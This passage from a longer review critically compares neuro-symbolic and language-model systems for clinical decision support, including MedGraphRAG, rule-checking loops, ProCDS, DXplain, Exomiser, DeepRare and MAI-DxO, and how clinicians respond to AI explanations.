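NeRD's rules influence its language model only during training, so they can't stop a wrong answer about a new patient. Other systems connect a ready-made language model to written knowledge while it answers. These systems differ mainly in what happens when the model's output conflicts with that knowledge.

In *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, Gorenshtein and colleagues sort 21 studies into four designs. They order them by "symbolic authority", meaning how far the written knowledge can override the model. Here is how each design would handle the patient with an eGFR of 27, with the median gain that the review gives for it:

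| Design | What happens in the metformin case | Median gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | The model turns the note into "eGFR = 27" and passes it to another program | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | The prompt contains the rule about 30, and the model writes the advice | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | A program adds facts about metformin and the kidneys to the prompt, and the model writes the advice | 26% |
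| Iterative validation | The model drafts advice, and a program tests it against the rule and can reject it | 40% |

Structured output ranks last in authority because nothing checks what the model extracted. But if the program that receives the output is a rule engine, its rules determine the decision. *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis* (Kim and Wang, 2025) goes further by using a language model to translate diagnostic manuals into a logic program. Experts can inspect and correct the program, and a solver derives the diagnosis from it. Most of the review's examples of structured output involve extraction. In one, Qwen2.5-7B extracted symptoms caused by chemotherapy to store in a knowledge graph, with an F1 of 0.87. We can therefore infer little from the 9% figure about systems in which rules determine the decision.

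A language model can ignore rules in its prompt. *Ensuring Inferential Reliability in Clinical LLMs* (2026) describes a strict version of such a prompt, which instructs Gemini 3.5 to reason within a formal proof system. Even then, a doctor can rely on the proof only if a separate program checks its steps.

### MedGraphRAG

The best-known retrieval system in the review is MedGraphRAG, which Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Graph RAG*, tested with six language models. It works as follows:

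1. A language model, Llama 3 70B, reads patient records and lists the entities in them, such as drugs and symptoms, with a short description of each.
2. The program links each entity to similar ones from medical papers and textbooks, and links those to definitions in the UMLS.
3. It tags each piece of the resulting graph by topic and groups similar pieces under broader and broader summaries.
4. When a question arrives, it follows the best-matching tags down to one piece of the graph. It takes the 60 most relevant entities there, along with their neighbours, and the answering model drafts a reply from them.
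5. It climbs back up through the summaries, and the model revises its reply at each level.

On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 got these scores:

| What GPT-4 had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 78.2% |
| Passages of text found by ordinary retrieval | 88.1% |
| GraphRAG, a general-purpose graph method | 88.9% |
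| MedGraphRAG | 91.3% |

Retrieval added 13.1 points, but 9.9 of those came from ordinary passages of text. MedGraphRAG's medical links and search method added 2.4 points over the general-purpose graph. The review reports a much larger lead for MedGraphRAG over GraphRAG, 81.2% against 69.2%, but in Wu and colleagues' results those two scores come from different language models.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are much more accurate even without a graph. The software vendor Respan lists GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 96% on MedQA, higher than GPT-4 scored with MedGraphRAG. A graph could still supply sources, or facts too recent or too local to be in a model's training data, but MedQA doesn't test for that.

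MedGraphRAG's links to sources also need careful reading, because the program records one entity as "the reference of" another when the similarity of their embeddings meets a threshold of 0.5. A link therefore shows only that two descriptions resemble each other. In practice, the citations were fairly good. On one set of questions, seven clinicians and five lay people rated their precision at 92 and their coverage at 86, compared with 86 and 77 for the best competing system.

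One of the paper's examples is a patient with COPD and heart failure. GraphRAG's answer suggested bronchodilators, which open the airways, but left out that some of them can worsen heart failure. MedGraphRAG's answer recommended beta blockers that act mainly on the heart, such as bisoprolol. Wu and colleagues present this as managing both conditions. Bisoprolol is a reasonable choice for the heart failure, but it doesn't treat COPD.

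MedGraphRAG's accuracy fell when it retrieved too many entities or too many levels of summary, because the extra material was less relevant. *MedJudgeRAG* addresses the same problem, that simply placing retrieved documents in front of a question can make a model's answers worse. Its model first judges what the evidence implies for each answer option and then decides how to use it.

### The checking loop

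In the fourth design, the knowledge base can refuse an answer. The review gives the procedure as a short algorithm. For our patient, with a limit of three checks, it might run like this:

1. The language model reads the note and drafts an answer: "Continue metformin."
2. A program translates the draft into a form that the rules can test, here *drug = metformin*, and looks up the patient's eGFR. Since 27 is below 30, the draft fails.
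3. The program adds the error to the prompt: "Metformin is contraindicated because the eGFR is 27."
4. The model writes a new draft: "Stop metformin and start linagliptin", a diabetes drug that doesn't need a lower dose in kidney disease.
5. The program tests the new draft. If it breaks no rule, the doctor sees it.
6. If the third draft fails as well, the system abstains, and the doctor has to decide without its advice.

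A draft that passes the check breaks none of the rules in the knowledge base, but it can still be wrong. A program with only the metformin rule would have passed the second draft even if it had recommended glyburide, an older tablet that can cause dangerously low blood sugar when the kidneys are failing.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong draft will pass the rules. Suppose a case is too hard for the model, so every draft is wrong in a new way, and the rules catch nine wrong drafts out of ten. A single draft has a 10% chance of getting through. With three drafts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. For such cases, allowing only a few retries and then abstaining is safer than letting the model try until a draft passes.

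The check also depends on where the program gets the eGFR. If it takes the number from the laboratory system, it can check the model independently. If the same model extracts the number from the note and misreads 27 as 72, the program wrongly approves the metformin. A missing result is riskier still, because an error message such as "no eGFR found" may prompt the model to make one up.

### Sleep apnoea and the rule of three

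*Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ProCDS, the system with the highest accuracy in the review. ProCDS sorts patients into high and low risk of obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. A language model turns the medical protocol into rules and the patient's record into facts. Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, then derives the result. If Prolog fails to produce a valid result, the model revises the facts and rules and Prolog runs again.

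The review's headline comparison, 99.5% for ProCDS against 82.6% without the logic, uses two different language models. The 99.5% is for ProCDS running on Llama 3, and the 82.6% is for GPT-3.5 instructed to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 did better without those instructions, at 85.2%, and BERT, a much smaller and older model trained for the task, reached 92.2%. A peer reviewer, whose comments appear with Tan and colleagues' paper on the conference website, suggested testing Llama 3 alone, but the published paper doesn't include that test. It does include a fair comparison for GPT-3.5, which rose from 85.2% to 99.6% with ProCDS.

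Much of that rise comes from how the patients were labelled. Tan and colleagues drew up 14 rules, had experts validate them, and classified a patient as high-risk if three or more applied. The test therefore measured how well each system could reproduce a count of rules. A logic program counts perfectly once it has the right facts, while GPT-3.5 often made mistakes. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether the 1,797 patients actually had sleep apnoea, which doctors normally confirm with an overnight recording.

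When the records were complete, running Prolog a second time raised accuracy with Llama 3 only from 99.38% to 99.49%. When the researchers hid two items of information for some patients, it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 91.4%. Tan and colleagues describe the extra pass as "filling in any gaps in the data", which is useful if the model finds the hidden information elsewhere in the record. But if it guesses a plausible body mass index, the guess will appear in the derivation as a fact about the patient.

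In the missing-data test, the paper describes hiding information for 10% of patients, which could lower accuracy by at most 10 points. But accuracy on the first pass fell by 14.5 points, so something else must have changed as well.

### Staging cancer from scan reports

Prenosil and colleagues connected GPT-4 to Plato-3, an expert system that checks what GPT-4 extracts from PET/CT reports. PET/CT scans show where a cancer is and how active it is. Plato-3 contains the rules of TNM staging, which classifies a cancer by the extent of the tumour and its spread to lymph nodes and other organs. According to Gorenshtein and colleagues, the combined system had an F1 of 1.00 on 206 cases, against 0.63 for the baseline, and gave the full chain of logic behind every conclusion. Plato-3 also blocked every attempt to get the system to reveal patients' identities, which GPT-4 alone failed to do.

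Cancer staging suits this design unusually well because the TNM rules, like tax law, define the right answer. Experts took 18 months to encode those rules. The remaining risk is misreading the report, and even a perfect result on 206 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

### Whether more authority brings bigger gains

The review's main finding, a rise in median gains from 9% to 40%, is less reliable than it looks because each figure is based on few studies. In the table of results, four studies have gains that fit the range reported for iterative validation: 5%, 20%, 59% and 61%. Their median is 40%, which matches the review's figure.

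That median depends heavily on how Gorenshtein and colleagues classified individual studies. A system for liver disease gained 15%, and the review's safety table lists it among systems that check answers and prompt the model again. Including it would lower the median to 20%. The system with the 5% gain appears elsewhere in the review as an example of retrieval, and removing it would raise the median to 59%.

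The gains are also relative to each study's baseline, which might be a language model, an older program or a set of rules. A system for sorting patients' messages by urgency raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.88, a gain of 226%, though the review's text gives 125.6% as the largest gain. A model that starts at 90% accuracy can gain at most 11%, however good its checker is. Designs that were compared with weak baselines will look better, and many of these baselines were weak by current standards. The most common choices were GPT-4 variants and Llama models.

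Readers can't easily use the review's ratings to pick out the better studies because its text and table conflict. The text lists all 21 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of their analysis, but the table lists 15 as low risk and 6 as high. One possible reason is that the text counts a missing calibration check (whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies) as a flaw, although according to the methods section this alone shouldn't lead to a high rating for most studies. The table's low rating for Tan and colleagues also doesn't account for the rule-based answer key.

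A checker plausibly helps more than a rule in the prompt, at least where the rules determine the answer, as in cancer staging. The evidence for how much it helps in general is poor. A better test would use one current model and the same patients, and give the model the same knowledge in each of the four ways.

### The gallbladder test

A newer study shows how the choice of test can favour a system. In *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, Ekingen and Ucdal (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer 30 multiple-choice questions, mainly about acute cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and related conditions. A knowledge graph held the Tokyo Guidelines 2018, which set out how to diagnose, grade and treat cholecystitis. When the two models disagreed, an arbitration step weighed their confidence and rejected answers that broke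 the guidelines.

The system got 29 of 30 questions right (96.7%). Ten general surgeons averaged 82.3%, ten gastroenterologists 78.7% and ten emergency doctors 71.0%. The best surgeon got 28 right. But the expert panel had based the correct answers on the same Tokyo Guidelines that the system contained, and the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. Ekingen and Ucdal acknowledge that this favours the system and interpret the result as better adherence to the guidelines.

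The study can't show that the knowledge graph was responsible, either. The two models agreed on 27 questions and were right on all of them. Each model alone would therefore have scored at least 90%, and arbitration can account for a lead of at most two questions. The prompts also contained the main criteria from the guidelines, and the paper doesn't report how the models did without them.

The checker caught two serious mistakes. One draft graded a case as mild even though the white cell count was above 18,000, which the guidelines class as moderate. Another recommended immediate surgery for a patient with unstable circulation.

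The system's one reported error was recommending early surgery for a 58-year-old man with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, when the panel preferred to drain his gallbladder first. The guidelines recommend different treatments for low-risk and high-risk patients, and this man was borderline. A rule can only cover such cases if someone has defined the cutoff between the two groups.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 172 errors by doctors in total, but the counts for the three specialties add up to 204. It also reports one error by the system, in a case of acute cholecystitis, but the breakdown by disease shows two, both in other categories. The broad result probably still holds, but the exact margins are unreliable.

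### When the checker is wrong

The most common problem in the review, reported by eight of the 21 studies, was outdated knowledge. Seven reported errors in entity linking. The liver system, for example, couldn't match the phrase "liver gunk" to any concept. Six found that checks against the written knowledge missed false statements, such as a claim that exercise had caused a patient's sepsis.

Small linking errors compound when a rule needs several concepts. A cancer system by García-Barragán and colleagues linked 88.3% of terms correctly. If a rule needs three concepts and the errors are independent, all three links are correct about 69% of the time (0.883³).

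If a retrieval system mistakes the kidney test for the growth factor receptor, it fetches irrelevant facts, but a good language model may ignore them and give the right advice from its training. A checker that makes the same mistake has no filtration rate to check, so it either approves the metformin or rejects every draft that includes it.

An outdated rule can be worse, because the loop makes the model replace a correct answer. A checker that still used the old creatinine cutoff for metformin would reject the drug for some patients who can now take it, and the model would have to propose something else.

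This danger grows as language models improve. Suppose the rules catch 80% of wrong answers but reject 2% of right ones. With a model that is right 80% of the time, they correctly reject 16% of all answers and mistakenly reject 1.6%, so about one rejection in eleven is mistaken. With a model that is right 97% of the time, the figures are 2.4% and 1.9%, and nearly half the rejections are mistaken. The rules still catch most of the errors, but a doctor who sees a rejection can no longer assume the model was at fault. Showing the doctor the rejected answer and the rule that blocked it would help.

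Checking also takes time and money. The review reports delays of 2 to 88 seconds for systems with a checker, and García-Barragán and colleagues reported a hundredfold increase in cost. Retrieval can also be slow. MedGraphRAG needed about 70 seconds per question. The gallbladder system was faster, averaging 8.4 seconds. A one-minute delay may be acceptable for a cancer report, but not for an alert shown while a doctor is prescribing.

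### Errors that more facts don't fix

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* compares a language model's reviews of the same 213 prescriptions with and without information from the drugs' package inserts. The model hallucinated, meaning it made a false or unsupported statement, on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without the inserts and 10 (4.7%) with them. Only one prescription had a hallucination with the inserts but not without them.

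Errors about doses and about what a drug is for fell from 26 to 2, while errors about drug interactions fell only from 16 to 8. Most of the remaining interaction errors were in prescriptions with more than two drugs. The model can usually copy a dose from one insert, but it has to combine information from several to judge an interaction.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), a larger study with similar findings, tested 11 models on seven tasks. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. General-purpose models gave a median of 76.6% of responses free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% for models specially trained on medical text. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%, without a knowledge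 base. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* points out that the 64–72% figure comes from one study and one set of tests. The share could differ for current models.

Suppose a patient's eGFR was 27 during a severe infection in March and is 62 now. A model that stops metformin because of the March result applies the correct cutoff to an outdated test. Retrieving the warning about metformin in severe renal impairment again would only reinforce the mistake. A checker could catch it with a rule that accepts only the latest result, provided the dates in the record are right.

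Mistakes about causes are harder to catch. For example, a language model might write that metformin damaged a patient's kidneys when the failing kidneys had let the drug build up. The triple *metformin, contraindicated in, severe renal impairment* is consistent with both accounts. To reject the false one, a checker would need explicit causal statements, like those in XPLAIN's model of digitalis, and a reliable way to translate the language model's sentence into the same terms.

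## How accurate the different kinds of system are

Adding rules or a graph often improves a language model's score, but this improvement doesn't show whether a system built on written knowledge can diagnose as accurately as an opaque model. If it can't, a hospital that requires checkable reasons will have to accept more wrong diagnoses. MYCIN matched specialists in 1979, before there were language models to compare it with. Fair comparisons are difficult now because the two kinds of system take different inputs and a language model is often out of date by the time a study of it is published.

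### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

DXplain is a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. Its knowledge base holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases, over 6,100 findings, and hundreds of thousands of entries relating the two. A doctor enters a patient's findings and gets a ranked list of diagnoses. Clicking on a diagnosis shows the findings that support it and others that would strengthen it.

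Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, using the versions available in early 2024. They had 36 difficult cases based on real patients, which they had received more than 20 years earlier and which, as far as they could tell, nobody had ever published. The language models were therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses per case, with these results:

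| System | Right diagnosis listed, no laboratory results | Right diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | In the top five, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 14 (39%) |
| GPT-4 | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. When laboratory results were included, DXplain led GPT-4 by only three cases. Feldman and colleagues cite a report by Rutledge, who gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the right diagnosis in its top six for 61% of them, or about 22. In their own test, GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in its top five for 13 cases and in its top ten for at most 18, judging by their scores. The prompt, the version of GPT-4 or the scoring must have changed the result by at least four cases, which is more than DXplain's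 lead.

DXplain also had more human help. The language models read each case as written, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team, who didn't know the diagnoses, translated every finding that at least two of the three had marked into those terms. Few busy doctors would enter a case so thoroughly. Doctors currently tend to enter only the findings they consider relevant, and when the researchers did the same, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 23 cases, as many as GPT-4. The physicians often disagreed about which findings were relevant. In a sample of cases, about half of the findings that anyone considered relevant were picked by only one of the three.

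Every correct diagnosis was in DXplain's knowledge base, so Feldman and colleagues could investigate why it had missed nine of them. One patient had cryoglobulinaemia, in which abnormal blood proteins clump together in the cold, but the disease's profile didn't include the abnormal antibody found in this patient. Another had three weeks of chest pain from an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and DXplain had counted the long duration too heavily against that diagnosis. An editor can correct both entries. DXplain also missed some rare diseases without any faulty entry, because it ranks common diseases higher when patients have only vague signs such as fever and anaemia. The researchers could see which diagnoses GPT-4 had missed, but it had no entries to inspect.

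The three systems missed different cases. At least one of them listed the right diagnosis for 33 of the 36 cases, counting every way the researchers entered them. But to benefit from this, a doctor might have to read up to 75 suggestions for one patient.

### Rare genetic diseases

Exomiser ranks genetic diseases by comparing a patient's features, coded in the Human Phenotype Ontology, with a profile of each disease. It can also use the patient's DNA sequence. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) tested Exomiser, without DNA data, and seven language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 diseases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases and in its top ten in 58.5%. The figures for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, were 23.6% and 36.8%.

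With so many cases, the gap can't be due to chance, but the test suited Exomiser. The language models got ontology terms set into standard sentences, without the details a doctor's own description would include. Several of the researchers also belong to the group that develops Exomiser. Because the ontology's disease profiles draw on published reports, some profiles may come partly from the same patients as the test cases. The language models may also have been trained on those reports. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of 4,917 similar cases in English, and did about as well in nine other languages. This fits the earlier result but isn't an independent check, since many of the same researchers used the same scoring method.

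Newer language models may do much better. According to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of 40 rare bone and joint diseases correctly. Those cases were different and may have been easier, so this 90% accuracy can't be compared directly with Exomiser's 35.5%. But Exomiser's lead over o1-preview is weak evidence that it would beat a current model.

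DeepRare combines a language model with tools of this kind. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. It converts the doctor's notes into Human Phenotype Ontology terms, and keeps the notes because the terms lose details such as timing.
2. It searches the web and a database of past cases, and runs existing diagnostic programs on the terms.
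3. If there is a DNA sequence, it ranks the patient's genetic variants. Exomiser is one of its components.
4. A language model, normally DeepSeek-V3, drafts a list of diagnoses from all this material.
5. It looks up each disease on the list and reconsiders. If it rejects them all, it goes back and searches again.

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on patients with DNA data from two Chinese hospitals. The figures are the share of patients for whom each system ranked the right disease first:

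| Hospital | Exomiser with DNA data | DeepRare without DNA data | DeepRare with DNA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, Shanghai (168 patients) | 55.9% | 39.9% | 69.1% |
| Hunan Children's (162 patients) | 58.0% | 33.3% | 63.6% |

DeepRare got about 22 more patients right than Exomiser in Shanghai, and 9 more in Hunan. DeepRare contains Exomiser, so these figures show how much the language model and the other sources add to Exomiser, not whether a language model could replace it.

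The language model also depended heavily on the tools. On public datasets without DNA data, DeepSeek-V3 ranked the right disease first 27% of the time alone and 57% of the time as part of DeepRare. Not all of this gain came from explicit medical knowledge, because the tools also retrieve web pages and similar patients. With published cases, a web search might find the original report unless the researchers blocked it, so the hospital patients are a more reliable test.

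Zhao and colleagues also found that language models alone generally did better than PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, two other programs that work from ontology terms. Reese and colleagues found the reverse with Exomiser, so the result seems to depend on which program and which cases researchers choose.

In another test, DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 64.4% of 163 patients, while five physicians experienced in rare diseases averaged 54.6%. The physicians could search the web, but they saw only the list of ontology terms and could not examine the patients as they could in a clinic.

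### What DeepRare's 95.4% measured

The 95.4% figure reported for DeepRare measures the accuracy of its references, although the abstract in *Nature* describes it as experts' "agreement on its reasoning chains". Ten physicians reviewed 180 cases, with three reviewing each case. They marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's diagnosis, and on average 95.4% of the references in a case passed. Those that failed included web addresses that DeepRare had made up.

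A reference can pass this test without having influenced the diagnosis. DeepRare might reach a diagnosis because a similar patient in its database had the disease, and then cite a sound review article it found while looking up the disease.

The references scored 95.4%, but DeepRare's first choice is right in only a little over half of cases on average, so the physicians must also have accepted many references for wrong diagnoses.

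### Language models on their own

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 language models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases. They revealed each case in stages and asked the models questions at every stage. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. The models did much worse on differential diagnosis, the list of possibilities that a doctor considers before the tests come back, and often failed more than 80% of these questions.

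That failure rate is partly due to strict scoring, since an answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model with an independent 85% chance of judging each of ten options correctly would get all ten right on only about 20% of questions (0.85¹⁰). On the study's separate measure of accuracy, the models scored only about 8 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on questions about which tests to order. Rao and colleagues also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, and did not compare the models with doctors.

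They conclude that language models settle on one answer too early and can't be trusted when information is scarce. Other results conflict with this. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians, including on real emergency cases. The summary suggests that such models could be especially useful early in a patient's care. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit Diagnosis*, GPT-5.1's top diagnosis was right for 64.7% of patients when it used records from the first 24 hours and 59.2% when it used the complete records. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the model needed the later information.

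Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to gather a patient's information itself, whereas most medical AI models take in all the symptoms and results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system and a simulation built to test it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions or orders tests. A separate language model that has the full case file replies, and makes up plausible results for tests the patient never had. Another language model grades MAI-DxO's final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

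In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One of the five keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, while the others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for consistency. A human doctor could read the whole debate, but it isn't a derivation like MYCIN's. The language model writes the probabilities itself, so they need not follow from the findings as a Bayesian network's do.

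The 2025 results show what the panel adds:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel's biggest effect was to cut costs by more than two thirds at about the same accuracy. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 improved accuracy far more than adding the panel to o3 did. Dmytro Syzov, writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), similarly reports that much of the improvement in the later *Science* study came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

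That study came out in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the journal's cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, against 47% for the physicians. Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that physicians without reference materials got 22% of the journal's cases right. Each physician worked alone, although in practice specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. The 83% is strong evidence that MAI-DxO would beat a generalist with reference materials on cases like these, but how it would compare with a hospital's specialists is unknown.

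### Whether checkable reasons cost accuracy

Using explicit knowledge does not seem to reduce accuracy where written rules define the right answer. In cancer staging, for example, adding an expert system to GPT-4 greatly improved its results. The loss of accuracy also looks small for tables of measurements, judging by Rudin's examples, and for the skin images on which NeRD came within about a percentage point of an opaque network.

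For rare genetic diseases, the most accurate system, DeepRare, combines both approaches but loses some transparency by doing so. Exomiser ranks diseases by a fixed calculation, while DeepRare uses a language model to weigh all the evidence and set the final order. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease wasn't in DeepRare's top five. The most common fault, in 82 of them, was giving some findings too much weight and others too little. Only five cases involved a factual error in the reasoning. DXplain made a similar weighting mistake with the aortic dissection, but its editors could find the faulty weight and change it, whereas DeepRare's language model has no such entry to correct. A hospital could show doctors Exomiser's ranking beside DeepRare's, so they would at least notice when the two disagree.

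Older knowledge-based programs are probably now much less accurate than current language models at open-ended diagnosis from a patient's story. DXplain's lead over GPT-4 was small and uncertain, and on Microsoft's cases o3 beat GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4, by 29 percentage points. The comparison is indirect because DXplain wasn't tested on Microsoft's cases, but it would be surprising if it were as accurate as a current model.

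An opaque model's suggestion may be acceptable at this stage, since a doctor can often confirm a diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. If a model suggests an unusual infection, a culture can check for it. The doctor needs better reasons to trust the suggestion when the confirming test is dangerous, or when treatment has to start before the result arrives. Knowledge-based programs can also help with the suggestions. Feldman and colleagues propose asking a language model to reconsider when DXplain lists a diagnosis that the model left out. Their preliminary work suggests that a language model could also code the findings for DXplain, which would remove much of the labour.

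All these comparisons use past or simulated cases, which leave out many of the patients a hospital sees. In DeepRare's two hospital groups with DNA data, genetic testing had confirmed every patient's diagnosis. But Chimirri and colleagues note that DNA sequencing finds a diagnosis in only 25–50% of patients with suspected rare diseases, so the 69.1% doesn't apply to everyone who has the test. MAI-DxO's 83% comes from unusually puzzling journal cases, which can't show how often the system would order an unnecessary biopsy for someone with a minor illness.

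Using a simulated patient also affects the result. Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* that the simulator's replies and the rules of the evaluation partly determine when a model stops asking questions. Microsoft's team had physicians review 508 of its simulator's replies. They flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But a real patient may forget a symptom or refuse a test, and results can take days to arrive.

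EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the MAI-DxO simulation did not establish whether patients would be better off. A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes early enough to change the treatment. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital.

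## What clinicians and regulators do with explanations

DXplain's team found faulty entries in the system by reviewing cases it had missed, when they already knew the right answers. A doctor on a ward has to judge an explanation before anyone knows the answer, usually with other patients waiting. Two randomised experiments have tested how well clinicians judge explanations, though neither used a symbolic system.

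### Heat maps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause. Each clinician assessed two cases without help, three with predictions from a normal model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

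One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which could have alerted a careful reader. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed that figure as follows:

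| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The maps may have had no effect, and even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave about a third of the harm in place.

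To benefit from the heat map, a clinician had to notice the bones, recognise thin bones as a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of infection. A clinician shown the rule "IF age ≥ 80 THEN pneumonia is likely" would not need to make these inferences. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on heat maps but much weaker evidence about derivations.

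### Written reasons from GPT-4

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations in words. They gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short history and a CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses, with no time limit. One group worked without help, and the other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, mistakes included:

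| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no help (95% interval) | How often they adopted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

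Step-by-step reasons worked best, beating the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. The last column only partly supports this, because radiologists who read the steps adopted wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. These rates are also based on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 when it wrote out its steps.

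GPT-4 got one more case right with step-by-step reasoning than with a bare diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gain. On cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. That group scored 94.0%, compared with 89.6% for the bare diagnosis and 95.8% for the ranked list. But a separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the step-by-step format, so it remains unclear whether the format itself helped.

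When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty steps, the radiologists still agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the steps were correct. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and skimmed the reasoning. GPT-4 alone also outscored every group of radiologists, so, as in TxGNN's user study, anything that made people agree with it more often could have raised their accuracy.

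Other studies have found little benefit from adding heat maps to a model's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further gain. In a survey described in the same review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and understandability, so how much doctors like explanations is not a good way to judge them.

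None of these experiments showed clinicians a derivation or measured patient outcomes. TxGNN's pilot showed people paths through a graph, but it didn't measure outcomes either.

### Why a doctor might not check

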